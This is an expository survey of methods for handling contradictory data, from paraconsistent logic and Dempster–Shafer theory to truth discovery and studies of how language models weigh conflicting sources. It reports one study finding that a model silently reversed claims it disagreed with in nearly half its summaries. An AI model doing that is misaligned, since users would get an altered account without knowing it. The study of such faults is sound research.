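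In a longer example, the logistics manager of a wine warehouse has a rule to send nothing to customers with poor credit, and the chief wine taster has a rule to send any wine near the end of its shelf life. Acme, a customer with poor credit, orders ten cases of an ageing Bordeaux, so the system concludes both that the warehouse should send the wine and that it should not. It also concludes, from the managing director's rules, that someone should check Acme's credit, and a programmer could go on to write the credit-check software. The labels on the two conflicting conclusions trace them to the logistics manager's rule, the wine taster's rule and the facts of the order. If the designers are confident of those facts, they know to consult the logistics manager and the wine taster.

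Hunter and Nuseibeh count the credit check as a universal inference, but it meets their definition only if the order itself is beyond doubt. Leaving out the order would also remove the contradiction, and then there would be no reason to check Acme's credit. Anyone who uses these methods has to decide first which inputs to hold fixed.

For the patient, quasi-classical logic supports both "avoid penicillin", labelled as coming from the letter, and "penicillin is safe", labelled as coming from the test. The doctor can use the labels to see which documents to examine, but not to decide which one to believe. If a program saves the answer "the patient is allergic or the hospital is on the Moon" as a new fact, a later proof can combine it with "the patient is not allergic" and conclude that the hospital is on the Moon. The program therefore has to keep such answers separate from its data. Hunter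 and Nuseibeh tested their method on small worked examples and left a large industrial trial for later.

### Asking a language model for both sides

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to language models in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*. They ask a model separately whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it, instead of asking whether the claim is true. The four possible pairs of answers resemble Belnap's values. If the model can only verify the claim, it treats the claim as true, and if it can only refute it, as false. If it can do both, it contradicts itself. If it can do neither, it lacks the knowledge or the claim is unclear to it. In one of their examples, a model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on whether one counts the people who were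 already there.

They tested the method on 800 questions with proposed answers, half of them right. The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. The six models, all now old, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each family. The researchers scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. Asking both questions raised the score by an average of 0.062. On SimpleQA, the larger models' score rose from 0.657 to 0.736.

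The improvement came with much lower coverage, which is the share of items that receive a verdict. The method gave no verdict when a model could do both or neither, which was the case for about 46% of the items. The ordinary method had to answer every question, but the new one was scored only on the questions it answered, so part of the gain may come from skipping hard ones. A fairer test would let the ordinary method skip its least confident answers too. Asking both questions also took 2.6 to 3 times as long.

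A model's verdict that it can both verify and refute a claim does not always mean that the evidence conflicts. On SimpleQA, with one style of prompt, the GPT models gave this verdict for 59% of the claims and almost never answered that they could do neither. The Claude models answered "both" for about 20% and "neither" for about 30%. The questions were the same, so much of the difference must come from the models' own tendencies. A model that tends to answer yes will often claim to both verify and refute the same thing.

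Allen and colleagues then connected GPT-4o to a program that reasons with a paraconsistent logic. They gave the program 28 general rules about medicines and 200 facts about individual drugs. Some of the rules were deliberately false, such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". The program drew 712 further conclusions and prompted GPT-4o to verify and refute each one. It found 92 contradictions between its conclusions and GPT-4o's answers. In 25 of them, the program had inferred that an opioid was not addictive, and in 11 that a beta-blocker was safe for people with asthma.

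The contradictions did not spread. For instance, the program still concluded that ibuprofen relieves pain, and GPT-4o gave the same answer. Drawing the 712 conclusions took only 0.006 seconds of the almost 13-minute run, nearly all of which was spent on calls to GPT-4o.

This is good evidence that the containment works, but weaker evidence that the system would find errors in a real medical database. The researchers planted the false rules themselves and chose well-known drugs, and a single false rule about opioids accounts for 25 of the 92 contradictions. They also prove that adding a language model preserves the logic's formal guarantees, but those guarantees cover the reasoning steps, not the truth of the model's answers. If GPT-4o confidently gives a wrong answer, it can lead to false conclusions like any other false fact in the database. The program also stores each answer to keep it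 the same throughout a proof, so an outdated answer remains until someone clears it.

The method would need a change before it could help with the patient's file, since a language model has learned nothing about this patient in training. Without any documents, it should be unable to verify or refute the allergy. Allen and colleagues suggest fetching relevant documents and including them in both questions. A model given the letter and the test might then answer "both", which would describe the file accurately.

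### Whether containment settles anything

One objection to all these methods is that they don't resolve the dispute. The patient needs an antibiotic, and learning that the allergy has the value "both" doesn't help the doctor choose one.

Shapiro (1987), in *Relevance Logic in Computer Science*, accepts that "both" usually indicates a problem that someone must still resolve. Until then, the logic is meant to keep the contradiction from polluting the rest of the database. This doesn't require anyone to believe that a contradiction could be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* describes the weakest form of paraconsistency as a safeguard against human error.

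A better reply is that undetected contradictions cannot be settled. As the previous section showed, language models miss many contradictions in long documents, so a large collection will probably contain some that no check has caught. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on paraconsistent logic likewise says that techniques for removing contradictions from databases have limited uses and cannot guarantee a consistent result. Belnap's marks and the restriction in quasi-classical logic protect a system even from contradictions it has not detected, but the method of consistent subsets has to find them first, which is one reason it takes more computation.

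Containing a contradiction also matters when the system later corrects its beliefs. Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez point out that most theories of how to do this assume the beliefs were consistent beforehand. The standard rules in those theories become trivial when the beliefs were inconsistent.

The objection still holds for the question in dispute. Containing the contradiction is enough for tonight's transfusion, which depends only on the blood group. But the choice of antibiotic depends on the allergy, and none of the three logical methods, as described here, takes into account that the test is right 95% of the time and the letter only 70%.

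## Estimating how reliable each source is

The 2023 test is right 95% of the time and the 2009 letter 70%. A system that has such figures can calculate how likely the allergy is in a few lines of arithmetic, provided the sources make their mistakes independently. Often the system has no such figures, and some sources have copied others. It can then estimate reliability from how the sources agree and disagree, but this sometimes gives the worst sources the highest scores.

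### Adding up evidence from known sources

Suppose a source is right with probability p, whichever answer is true. If the patient is allergic, the source reports an allergy with probability p. If not, it reports one by mistake with probability 1 − p. The odds of an allergy are the probability of an allergy divided by the probability of none. By Bayes' rule, a report of an allergy multiplies these odds by p/(1 − p). For the letter, p is 0.7, so it multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

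A second source multiplies the odds again if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so each source that reports an allergy adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the log-odds, and each source that reports none subtracts it. A total of L corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−L).

A source that is right half the time has a weight of 0. The letter's weight is 0.847 and the test's is 2.944, about three and a half times as much. A source that is right 30% of the time has a weight of −0.847, so its report is evidence for the opposite answer.

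Without the record, an allergy is as likely as not, so the log-odds start at 0. Three ways of counting the same record give different results:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 against 1 | "Allergic" |
| Weights, with all three records as independent | 0.847 + 0.847 − 2.944 = −1.250 | 22% chance of an allergy |
| Weights, with the letter and its copy counted once | 0.847 − 2.944 = −2.097 | 11% chance of an allergy |

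The majority vote goes against the best evidence because it gives a letter the same weight as a test. Counting the copied summary as a separate source doubles the estimated chance of an allergy.

The 11% also depends on the assumed share of such patients who are allergic. If only one in ten were, the same letter and test would put the chance of an allergy at about 1%. The calculation also assumes that the letter and test really conflict, so it fails if the allergy has faded since 2009.

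### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's example

A source may also be unable to choose between some of the answers. Dempster–Shafer theory handles this by having each source distribute a total weight of 1, called mass, over sets of answers. Mass on the set of all answers represents not knowing which answer is right. Dempster's rule combines two sources in four steps.

1. Take every pair of sets, one from each source, and multiply their masses.
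2. Give each product to the answers that the two sets have in common.
3. Discard the product if they have none in common.
4. Divide the remaining masses by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.

Dempster's rule is the same as multiplying probabilities when both sources put all their mass on single answers. For the letter and the test, it also gives 11%.

Lotfi Zadeh criticised Dempster's rule with a well-known example, and his paper *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986) presented the dispute to AI researchers. Two doctors examine a patient. One gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The rule treats the diagnoses as mutually exclusive, so it discards the product for meningitis and concussion, 0.9801, and the two products of 0.0099 that pair a tumour with another diagnosis. Only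 the product for the tumour remains, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dividing it by the total that remains gives 1, so the rule makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the modelling was at fault, not the rule. The first doctor's figures leave exactly zero for concussion, which rules it out, and the second doctor's do the same for meningitis. If both doctors were right about that, a tumour would be the only disease left. Ordinary probability gives the same answer from the same figures. This reply seems correct to me, but it means that whoever supplies the figures has to be very careful, because a careless zero can overrule everything else.

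Discounting is the usual protection. To discount a source by 10%, a system multiplies all its masses by 0.9 and puts the remaining 0.1 on "I don't know", which here is the set of all three diagnoses. Each doctor then gives 0.891 to the diagnosis they favour, 0.009 to the tumour and 0.1 to the full set. Dempster's rule combines these to give meningitis and concussion about 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01, with 0.05 left uncommitted.

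*Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for the R statistics package dst, gets a similar result without discounting. It assumes that one doctor or the other is right, instead of both, and ends with probabilities of 0.495 for meningitis, 0.495 for concussion and 0.01 for the tumour. The drawback of this "or" rule is that two doctors who agree no longer strengthen each other's case.

A discount should cover only doubts that the reliability figure leaves out, such as whether the laboratory mixed up two patients' samples. The test's 95% already allows for its mistakes. Discounting both the letter and the test by another 10% would raise the mass on an allergy from 11% to 21%, mainly by weakening the better source. Discounting also doesn't correct for one source copying another, since Dempster's rule, like the log-odds rule, treats its sources as independent. Daniel's *Several Notes on Belief Combination*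 lists independence and reliability among the often misunderstood aspects of combining beliefs.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Web pages rarely come with a figure for how often they are right. If many sources answer the same questions, a system can estimate the true answers and the reliability of the sources together, which researchers call truth discovery. The usual method is a loop:

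1. Guess the answer to every question, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each source by the share of its answers that match the guesses.
3. Vote again, giving each source the weight ln(p/(1 − p)) for its score p.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

In this invented example, a family doctor's notes, a pharmacy's list and a ward chart record whether five other patients are allergic to penicillin:

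| Patient | Doctor's notes | Pharmacy's list | Ward chart | Round 1: majority | Round 2: weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Matches with round 1 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | | |
| Weight in round 2 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.29 | | |
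| Matches with round 2 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | | |

Before calculating a weight, the program adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each source's score, so that a perfect score doesn't produce an infinite weight. The doctor's notes go from four out of five to five out of seven, which gives them a weight of 0.92. In round 2, they outweigh the other two sources combined on patient 5, by 0.92 to 0.58. A third round changes no answers, so the loop stops.

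The program overruled a two-source majority because each of those sources had lost two other votes. This is weak evidence, because a source that tossed a coin for every patient would match at least four of five answers 19% of the time.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents an early and still widely used version, designed for errors in patient records. It keeps a probability for every possible answer instead of a single guess, and it estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake. Suppose a clerk records 90% of real allergies but also records one for 40% of patients who have none. A "yes" from this clerk adds ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 to the log-odds of an allergy, while a "no" subtracts ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79. A single overall figure, like the letter's 70%, doesn't show this difference.

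TruthFinder (Yin, Han and Yu, 2007) applied the loop to websites. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) pointed out a weakness in it. TruthFinder calculates the probability that at least one of the sources behind an answer is right and ignores the sources behind other answers. In its basic form, it would give the patient's allergy a probability of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91% from the letter and the summary, and "not allergic" 95% from the test. TruthFinder therefore needs an extra factor to lower its confidence.

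Dong and colleagues count the evidence on all sides and allow for more than two possible answers. If a question has n possible wrong answers, a source with reliability p gets the weight ln(np/(1 − p)). With one wrong answer, this is the log-odds rule again. With ten, even a source that is right only 40% of the time gets a weight of 1.90, because sources that are wrong usually give different wrong answers. Agreement is therefore much better evidence on a question such as "Who wrote this book?" than on a yes-or-no question, as long as the sources haven't copied one another.

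### Detecting copies

False reports spread when sources copy each other. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. Truth discovery can make this problem worse than a simple vote would. Copies agree with each other, so they win the first round of voting and get high reliability scores, which give them more weight in the next round.

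Dong and colleagues (2009) were the first to look for copying as part of truth discovery. They reasoned that shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. With the settings they used for a collection of bookshops (a 20% error rate, 100 possible wrong answers, and copiers that copy 80% of their entries), their formula multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2 for each shared right answer and by 400 for each shared wrong answer, and divides them by five for each disagreement.

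Detecting copying and finding wrong answers depend on each other, so the program adds copy detection to the loop. In the paper's example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is right about all five, and the fourth and fifth have copied from the third with some changes. A majority vote is wrong about three researchers. At first, the program also estimates an 87% probability of copying between the first two sources, because they share three answers. Once it classifies those answers as true, the estimate falls to 18%, and it gets four researchers right. Adding accuracy scores corrects the fifth. The first source's estimated reliability rises from 52% to 97% over eleven rounds.

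A source that copies from others may also check some entries or add its own, so the program reduces that source's vote instead of removing it. For example, if three sources agree and there is a 40% chance for each pair that one copied from the other, together they count as about 2.1 votes.

The researchers tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about a book's authors. They checked 100 books against their covers:

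| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Scores for accuracy only | 79% |
| Copy detection only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with partial credit for similar author lists | 89% |

TruthFinder got 83% of the books right. The bookshops that others apparently copied most were not especially accurate, and a majority vote among just ten of them was right for only 58%.

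Copy detection would not help much with the patient's file. A yes-or-no question has only one possible wrong answer, so by the same formula a shared mistake raises the odds of copying only about fourfold. The letter and the summary share only one answer, and the program couldn't determine whether that answer was wrong. A written record that the 2015 author copied the letter is much better evidence than anything the program could infer.

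### Too few claims and too many subjects

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google used truth discovery on a far larger scale, with 2.8 billion facts that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion web pages. The programs introduced more errors than the pages contained, so the researchers estimated the reliability of both. In one example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs of varying quality turn this into twelve reports of each nationality. A system that blamed the pages for all the false reports would distrust some pages that were right. RAG systems face the same problem, because a language model may misread a good document.

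Most pages also make too few claims to be judged on their own. The programs found fewer than five facts on 74% of the pages, so the researchers combined pages from the same website until they had enough facts. They scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. The bookshops posed a similar problem because fewer than 1% of the possible pairs of shops had at least ten books in common.

The scores measured something other than popularity. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, Google's measure of how other pages link to a site, but all 15 were in the bottom half for reliability. The researchers also examined 100 sites with high reliability scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the rest scored highly because of trivial facts. A site about Hindi films, for instance, can be right thousands of times by listing each film's language as Hindi, but that is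 little evidence that its release dates are right.

A source's reliability therefore depends on the subject. One baseline in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) estimates each source's expertise separately for each subject. But dividing the claims by subject leaves fewer for each estimate, and combining pages to get more claims mixes subjects together. The letter's 70% applies to letters about allergies and should not be used for the same doctor's notes on, say, blood pressure.

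### When the sources are language models

Developers now often ask several language models the same question and combine the answers. But the models' mistakes are far from independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that the models share training data, model families and post-training methods.

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested how this affects truth discovery. The 13 agents ran on five small open models. Six used Llama 3.2 with different prompts or procedures, four used versions of Qwen 2.5, and three used other models. On 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the Llama agents were right 43–49% of the time and the Qwen agents 76–83%.

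A majority vote got 62.4% of the questions right, but Dawid and Skene's method got only 50.0%. It ranked the Llama agents as the most reliable because they agreed with each other, and its answers matched the most common Llama answer on 98.8% of the questions. The method itself worked properly on simulated agents with independent mistakes, where it scored 99.2% and the majority vote scored 97.8%.

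The simplest correction is to count all agents built on the same model as about one vote. This raised accuracy to 71.6%, and on a larger set of 10,000 questions it scored 70.7%, against 67.4% for the majority vote. But the correction helps only if the largest group of agents sharing a model is weak. Berti-Equille also tried hundreds of smaller combinations of the same agents. When the largest group was not the most accurate, the correction beat the majority vote on MMLU in 98% of randomly chosen combinations. When it was the most accurate, the correction did worse in 84%. Two statistics that a system could calculate without knowing the right answers did not reliably distinguish the two cases.

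Looking for shared mistakes fails if the copies are in the majority. Berti-Equille added simulated agents that all gave the same wrong answers to a set of school science questions. Once these agents outnumbered the others, the system treated their answers as true, so they no longer seemed to share any mistakes. Accuracy was about 46%, compared with about 86% when agents were grouped by the model they ran on. Knowing where the answers came from was more useful than any pattern in them, as it is for the patient's summary.

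However, choosing models from different companies may not be enough. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models used as judges were worth only about two independent ones. Models from the same family made only slightly more similar mistakes than models from different families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different families. Berti-Equille's results may differ because several of the agents used there were near-copies of a single small model. Dawid and Skene's method again did worse than the majority vote on one of the four datasets in *Nine Judges* (70.7% to 72.0%), but slightly better on another (89.5% to 88.7%).

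### Why agreement needs an anchor

These failures have a common cause, which the table of five patients also illustrates. The loop marked the doctor's notes as right about all five patients and the other two sources as right about two each. If every answer is reversed, the doctor's notes are wrong about all five, and the pharmacy's list and the ward chart are each right about three. Both explanations fit the three columns equally well. The loop reached the first only because it started from the majority answers.

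Asking more questions would not remove the symmetry. On yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely beforehand, agreement can show that some sources belong together, but not whether they are right or consistently wrong. Settling that requires something beyond the sources' answers, such as an assumption that most sources are better than chance or, more safely, a set of questions with known answers.

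Known answers can help a lot. In the Google study, Dong and colleagues first gave every page the same starting reliability of 80%. When they instead based the starting scores on Freebase, a large database of facts, the average squared error of the program's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. The test answers also came largely from Freebase, which may have exaggerated the improvement.

A few known answers can help, depending on how the system uses them. Berti-Equille found that supplying the right answers to as many as 20% of the questions barely changed the results on the rest. But using 20 known answers to pick the best agent, then relying on that agent alone, gave 80.5% accuracy on the 160 MMLU questions, compared with 71.1% when each model counted as one vote. Picking the best agent also beat every way of combining the answers on two of the other three benchmarks, and on the last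 nearly all the agents were right anyway. Twenty questions were enough to find a good agent because the gaps between these agents were large, but closely matched sources would need many more.

The assessment of the patient's file depends on the figures of 70% and 95%, which could not be worked out from the three entries alone. A hospital could estimate the first figure by retesting a sample of patients whose old letters mention an allergy. This would be more informative than comparing thousands of letters with their own copies.

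A RAG system also has to apply the weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) does this outside the language model, by obtaining an answer from each source's documents and taking a weighted vote. Leaving the weighing to the model seems to achieve less. When Liu and colleagues had a model judge the trustworthiness of its documents before it revised its answers, its score on a test of common misconceptions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.03) between a source's reliability and how much models changed their answers in response to that source.

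## How language models choose between sources that disagree

Most chatbots have no separate program to weigh their sources, so the language model itself may follow one document, combine several or ignore them all. Models prefer some kinds of source to others, and these preferences are mostly sensible, but repeating a claim can reverse them. A model may also answer from the worse source even when it can identify the better one.

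### A ranking of invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models. To isolate the effect of the source, they invented both the facts and the sources, so no model could have learned the answers or the sources' reputations in training. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other things, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to an equally plausible value. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

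They measured a model's preference in four steps.

1. Show the model two small tables that disagree, without sources, and ask a question with two possible answers, A and B. Record the probability that the model gives to A.
2. Show the same tables with a source named for each, and record the new probability of A.
3. Subtract the first probability from the second.
4. Do the same with the tables in the opposite order, because models tend to favour one position, and average over all the pairs.

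Suppose the probability that a model picks table A rises from 50% to 62% when table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social media user. The model's preference for the registry is then 12 percentage points. Subtracting the original 50% removes any tendency to pick A for other reasons.

All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one without. Across the models, government agencies ranked first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

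### Whether favouring institutions is a bias

This experiment can't show whether the ranking is right, because the claims were fictional and neither one in a pair was true. There is a reasonable case for the ranking, since a civil registry records births as part of its work and a stranger on social media usually has no special knowledge of them. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good. Models seem to show a similar preference when they check facts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that notes written by a language model for the social network X cited sources with higher credibility ratings than notes written by people did. Some researchers treat such a ranking as the correct answer. The grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) rank official documents first, followed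 by research institutions, credible media, company statements and personal blogs.

However, Schuster and colleagues point out that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that institutions can drown out marginalised people who are more credible about their own situation. They also cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found an individual, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. With real news sites, models seem to respond to popularity more than reliability. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* found that how much a model changed its answer had a correlation of 0.07 with a site's popularity, about twice the correlation with its reliability, though both are tiny. Asking several models may not help, because *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that different models have similar preferences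 among real news outlets, journals and online shops.

The ranking is a defensible starting point for routine facts when nothing else is known about the sources. It becomes a bias when it outweighs better evidence about a particular source. In the allergy case, the hospital summary looks more official than the letter but only copies it.

### Repetition can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues then set one government agency against social media users who made the opposite claim. They presented the users' claim in three ways:

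| How the users' claim appeared | Average change in preference | Which source the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 points | Government |

Showing the models one user's table twice moved them by 30 points, even though the repetition added no evidence. Naming a second user, which can be new evidence, moved them by only 6 points. Software should therefore mark or remove the copied summary before a model reads the patient's file.

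Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on 1,500 pairs of claims. The main goal was to make it answer a question with a repeated table as the original model had answered without the repetition. A second goal, with a quarter of the weight, was to leave its other answers unchanged. They also added a prompt about credibility.

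When a government claim competed with one that had no source, the training cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.55, or by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the competing claim came from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government source rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. Before the training, repetition had affected this model about ten times as much as the difference between a government agency and a social media user.

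The improvement carried over to kinds of source that were not in the training examples, which contained only newspapers and private individuals. But the copies in this test were exact, so a program could have deleted them. On the web, people reword what they copy, and nobody has shown that the fine-tuned model would resist reworded copies.

Repetition affects models differently. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models act as social media users. Each model saw one statement in five successive news feeds and then rated it alongside new ones. Gemma-3-4B rated repeated statements as truer. Qwen2.5-7B also rated them higher for qualities such as importance and interest, which suggests a general effect of familiarity. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change. No statement was paired with a conflicting one, so the test shows how repetition affects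 belief in a single claim but not how it affects the choice between conflicting claims.

A user can also repeat a falsehood over a long conversation. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026), a news release about a journal paper, describes a test of seven models. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least, and all seven did worse on obscure topics. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, but four models corrected all their errors when given a second chance. The models were already old when the paper came out, with GPT-3.5 dating from 2022 and the newest, DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025.

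### Recognising the better source and answering from it

Asking a model which of two sources is more credible does not reliably show how it will choose between them. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with behaviour for 15 pairings of sources in each of the 13 models, a total of 195 comparisons. The stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but stronger in 139 comparisons, and in the opposite direction in 38. For example, Gemma-3-27B rated older people as more credible when asked, but favoured claims from younger people when it answered questions.

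Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a similar gap in larger commercial models. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources that ranged from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous rants. An encyclopedia article might give an agency's budget as $11 billion, and a short story might mention $9.5 billion. The prompts told the models to disregard untrustworthy documents. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the different sources:

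| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "I don't know" when the only relevant document is untrustworthy | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Answer from the more reliable of two documents | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Keep the less reliable document's claims out of a summary | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

OpenAI's o3 was good at choosing between two documents, with an error rate of 8% or less for all but one pair of sources. But it almost always repeated a figure from fan fiction when no better document was available. A model can therefore choose well between contradictory sources and still accept an unreliable one when it has nothing to compare it with.

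Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified the better source but didn't use it. Given two news articles that disagreed about the colour of Colin Powell's shirt, it wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but answered "I don't know". The test counts this as an error, though a cautious answer does less harm than a false one. In another case, it wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included in its summary a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. The models tested date from early 2025 or before.

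*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* separates two causes of the problem. When the researchers asked models to rate each news site before reconsidering an answer, the ratings correlated with published reliability scores at 0.41. How much the models changed their answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46. So the models partly misjudged the sites and then only partly acted on their judgements. Asking for ratings first raised the correlation between the size of the changes and the sites' true reliability, but only to about 0.09. Weighing the sources outside the model, as in the previous section, would remove the second cause.

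Models also rarely decline to choose. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with "Can't be answered" as a third option, which was arguably the right answer when neither claim had a source. Eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 10%, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than 50%.

### The language of a source

Östling and Kurfalı (*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, 2026) tested whether the language of a claim affects whether a model chooses it. They inserted two contradictory sentences into a collection of news articles. For example, one sentence named John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band, and the other named John Ashwren. The two sentences were usually in different languages, chosen from Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish. The researchers then swapped the languages and asked the model again. If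 the model chose the claim in the same language both times, they counted this as a preference for that language.

When they gave a name, all 12 models nearly always gave only one of the two. GPT-5.2, the most capable of them, never gave both names in 2,400 answers from collections of about 1,000 words, and did so in 13 of 2,400 answers from collections of about 25,000 words. The prompt asked for the full name only, which discouraged the models from mentioning a conflict. Without that instruction, they gave both names more often but still missed most of the conflicts. The researchers also set the models to reason as little as possible, so the models might do better with longer reasoning.

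Models favoured claims in each of the other languages over conflicting claims in Russian, whether the model came from China or the West. They had no similar trouble finding answers in collections entirely in Russian, so poor reading of the language doesn't explain the result. In the longest collections, models tended to favour Chinese. Many also favoured the language of the question, so two people who ask the same thing in different languages may get different answers.

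Östling and Kurfalı conclude that language decided at most 10% of the choices, but this seems to understate its effect for some pairs of languages. They compare each pair's count with a maximum of 1,200, which is the total for all ten pairs, although their design allows only 120 comparisons per pair. In the 120 comparisons between English and Russian, GPT-5-mini followed English 93 times and Russian 4 times, so language decided about 80% of them.

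### Trained memory against a supplied document

When a document contradicts a model's trained memory, research from 2025 and 2026 shows models making mistakes in both directions.

In some tests, a wrong document leads a model to abandon knowledge it has. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, asked models the same questions with right and wrong supporting facts. Of the questions each model answered correctly without documents, Qwen3.5-35B got only 8% right with wrong facts in the context and Llama-3.1-8B got 12%, although the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge. With wrong facts, Llama usually gave no answer, and it repeated a falsehood in about 20% of cases. When the models first listed what they knew about the facts in the context, Qwen got 67% right and Llama got 32%.

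In other tests, a model's beliefs override the document. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, had models summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the model agreed with and the other an opposing claim. A faithful summary reports either claim as written, with a separate warning if necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99% of the documents it agreed with but only 67% of those making the opposing claim. The gap was 7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 26 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. On topics where models have no firm belief, such as political opinions, nearly all summaries were faithful when the models answered directly.

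Users can also detect one kind of failure more easily than the other. When a document made an unsafe or socially sensitive claim, Claude often refused to summarise it, which a user can see. One version of Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reversed the claim without notice in 47% of its summaries. A doctor who asked for a summary of an unusual record could unknowingly receive a "corrected" version.

*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) reports that when a false document contradicted a model's trained answer, GPT-4o-mini kept that answer in 47.1% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B in 42.5%. These figures probably overstate the effect, because the study counted the trained answer as kept whenever its probability was still above 5%, even if the model would have written something else.

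The results are compatible because the tasks and claims differ. Pham Van and Tran used mostly obscure facts and asked for the truth, while Zahraei and colleagues used many claims that models have learned to reject and asked for a report. Models may have no simple internal setting that controls the balance between context and memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites a 2025 study of attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words. That study found that heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured memory could switch roles when the conflict changed slightly.

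Pham Van and Tran also prove that no fixed rule for choosing between memory and documents works best everywhere. Give a system 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Let π be the share of documents that are right. The average score of any fixed rule is then

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0),

where S(1) is its score when every document is right and S(0) its score when every document is wrong. On a graph, this is a straight line. Always following the document scores 0.8 if 90% of documents are right, but −0.4 if only 30% are. Always following a memory that is right 60% of the time scores 0.2 in both cases. A system that knows π can choose the better rule each time, so it does at least as well as either rule everywhere.

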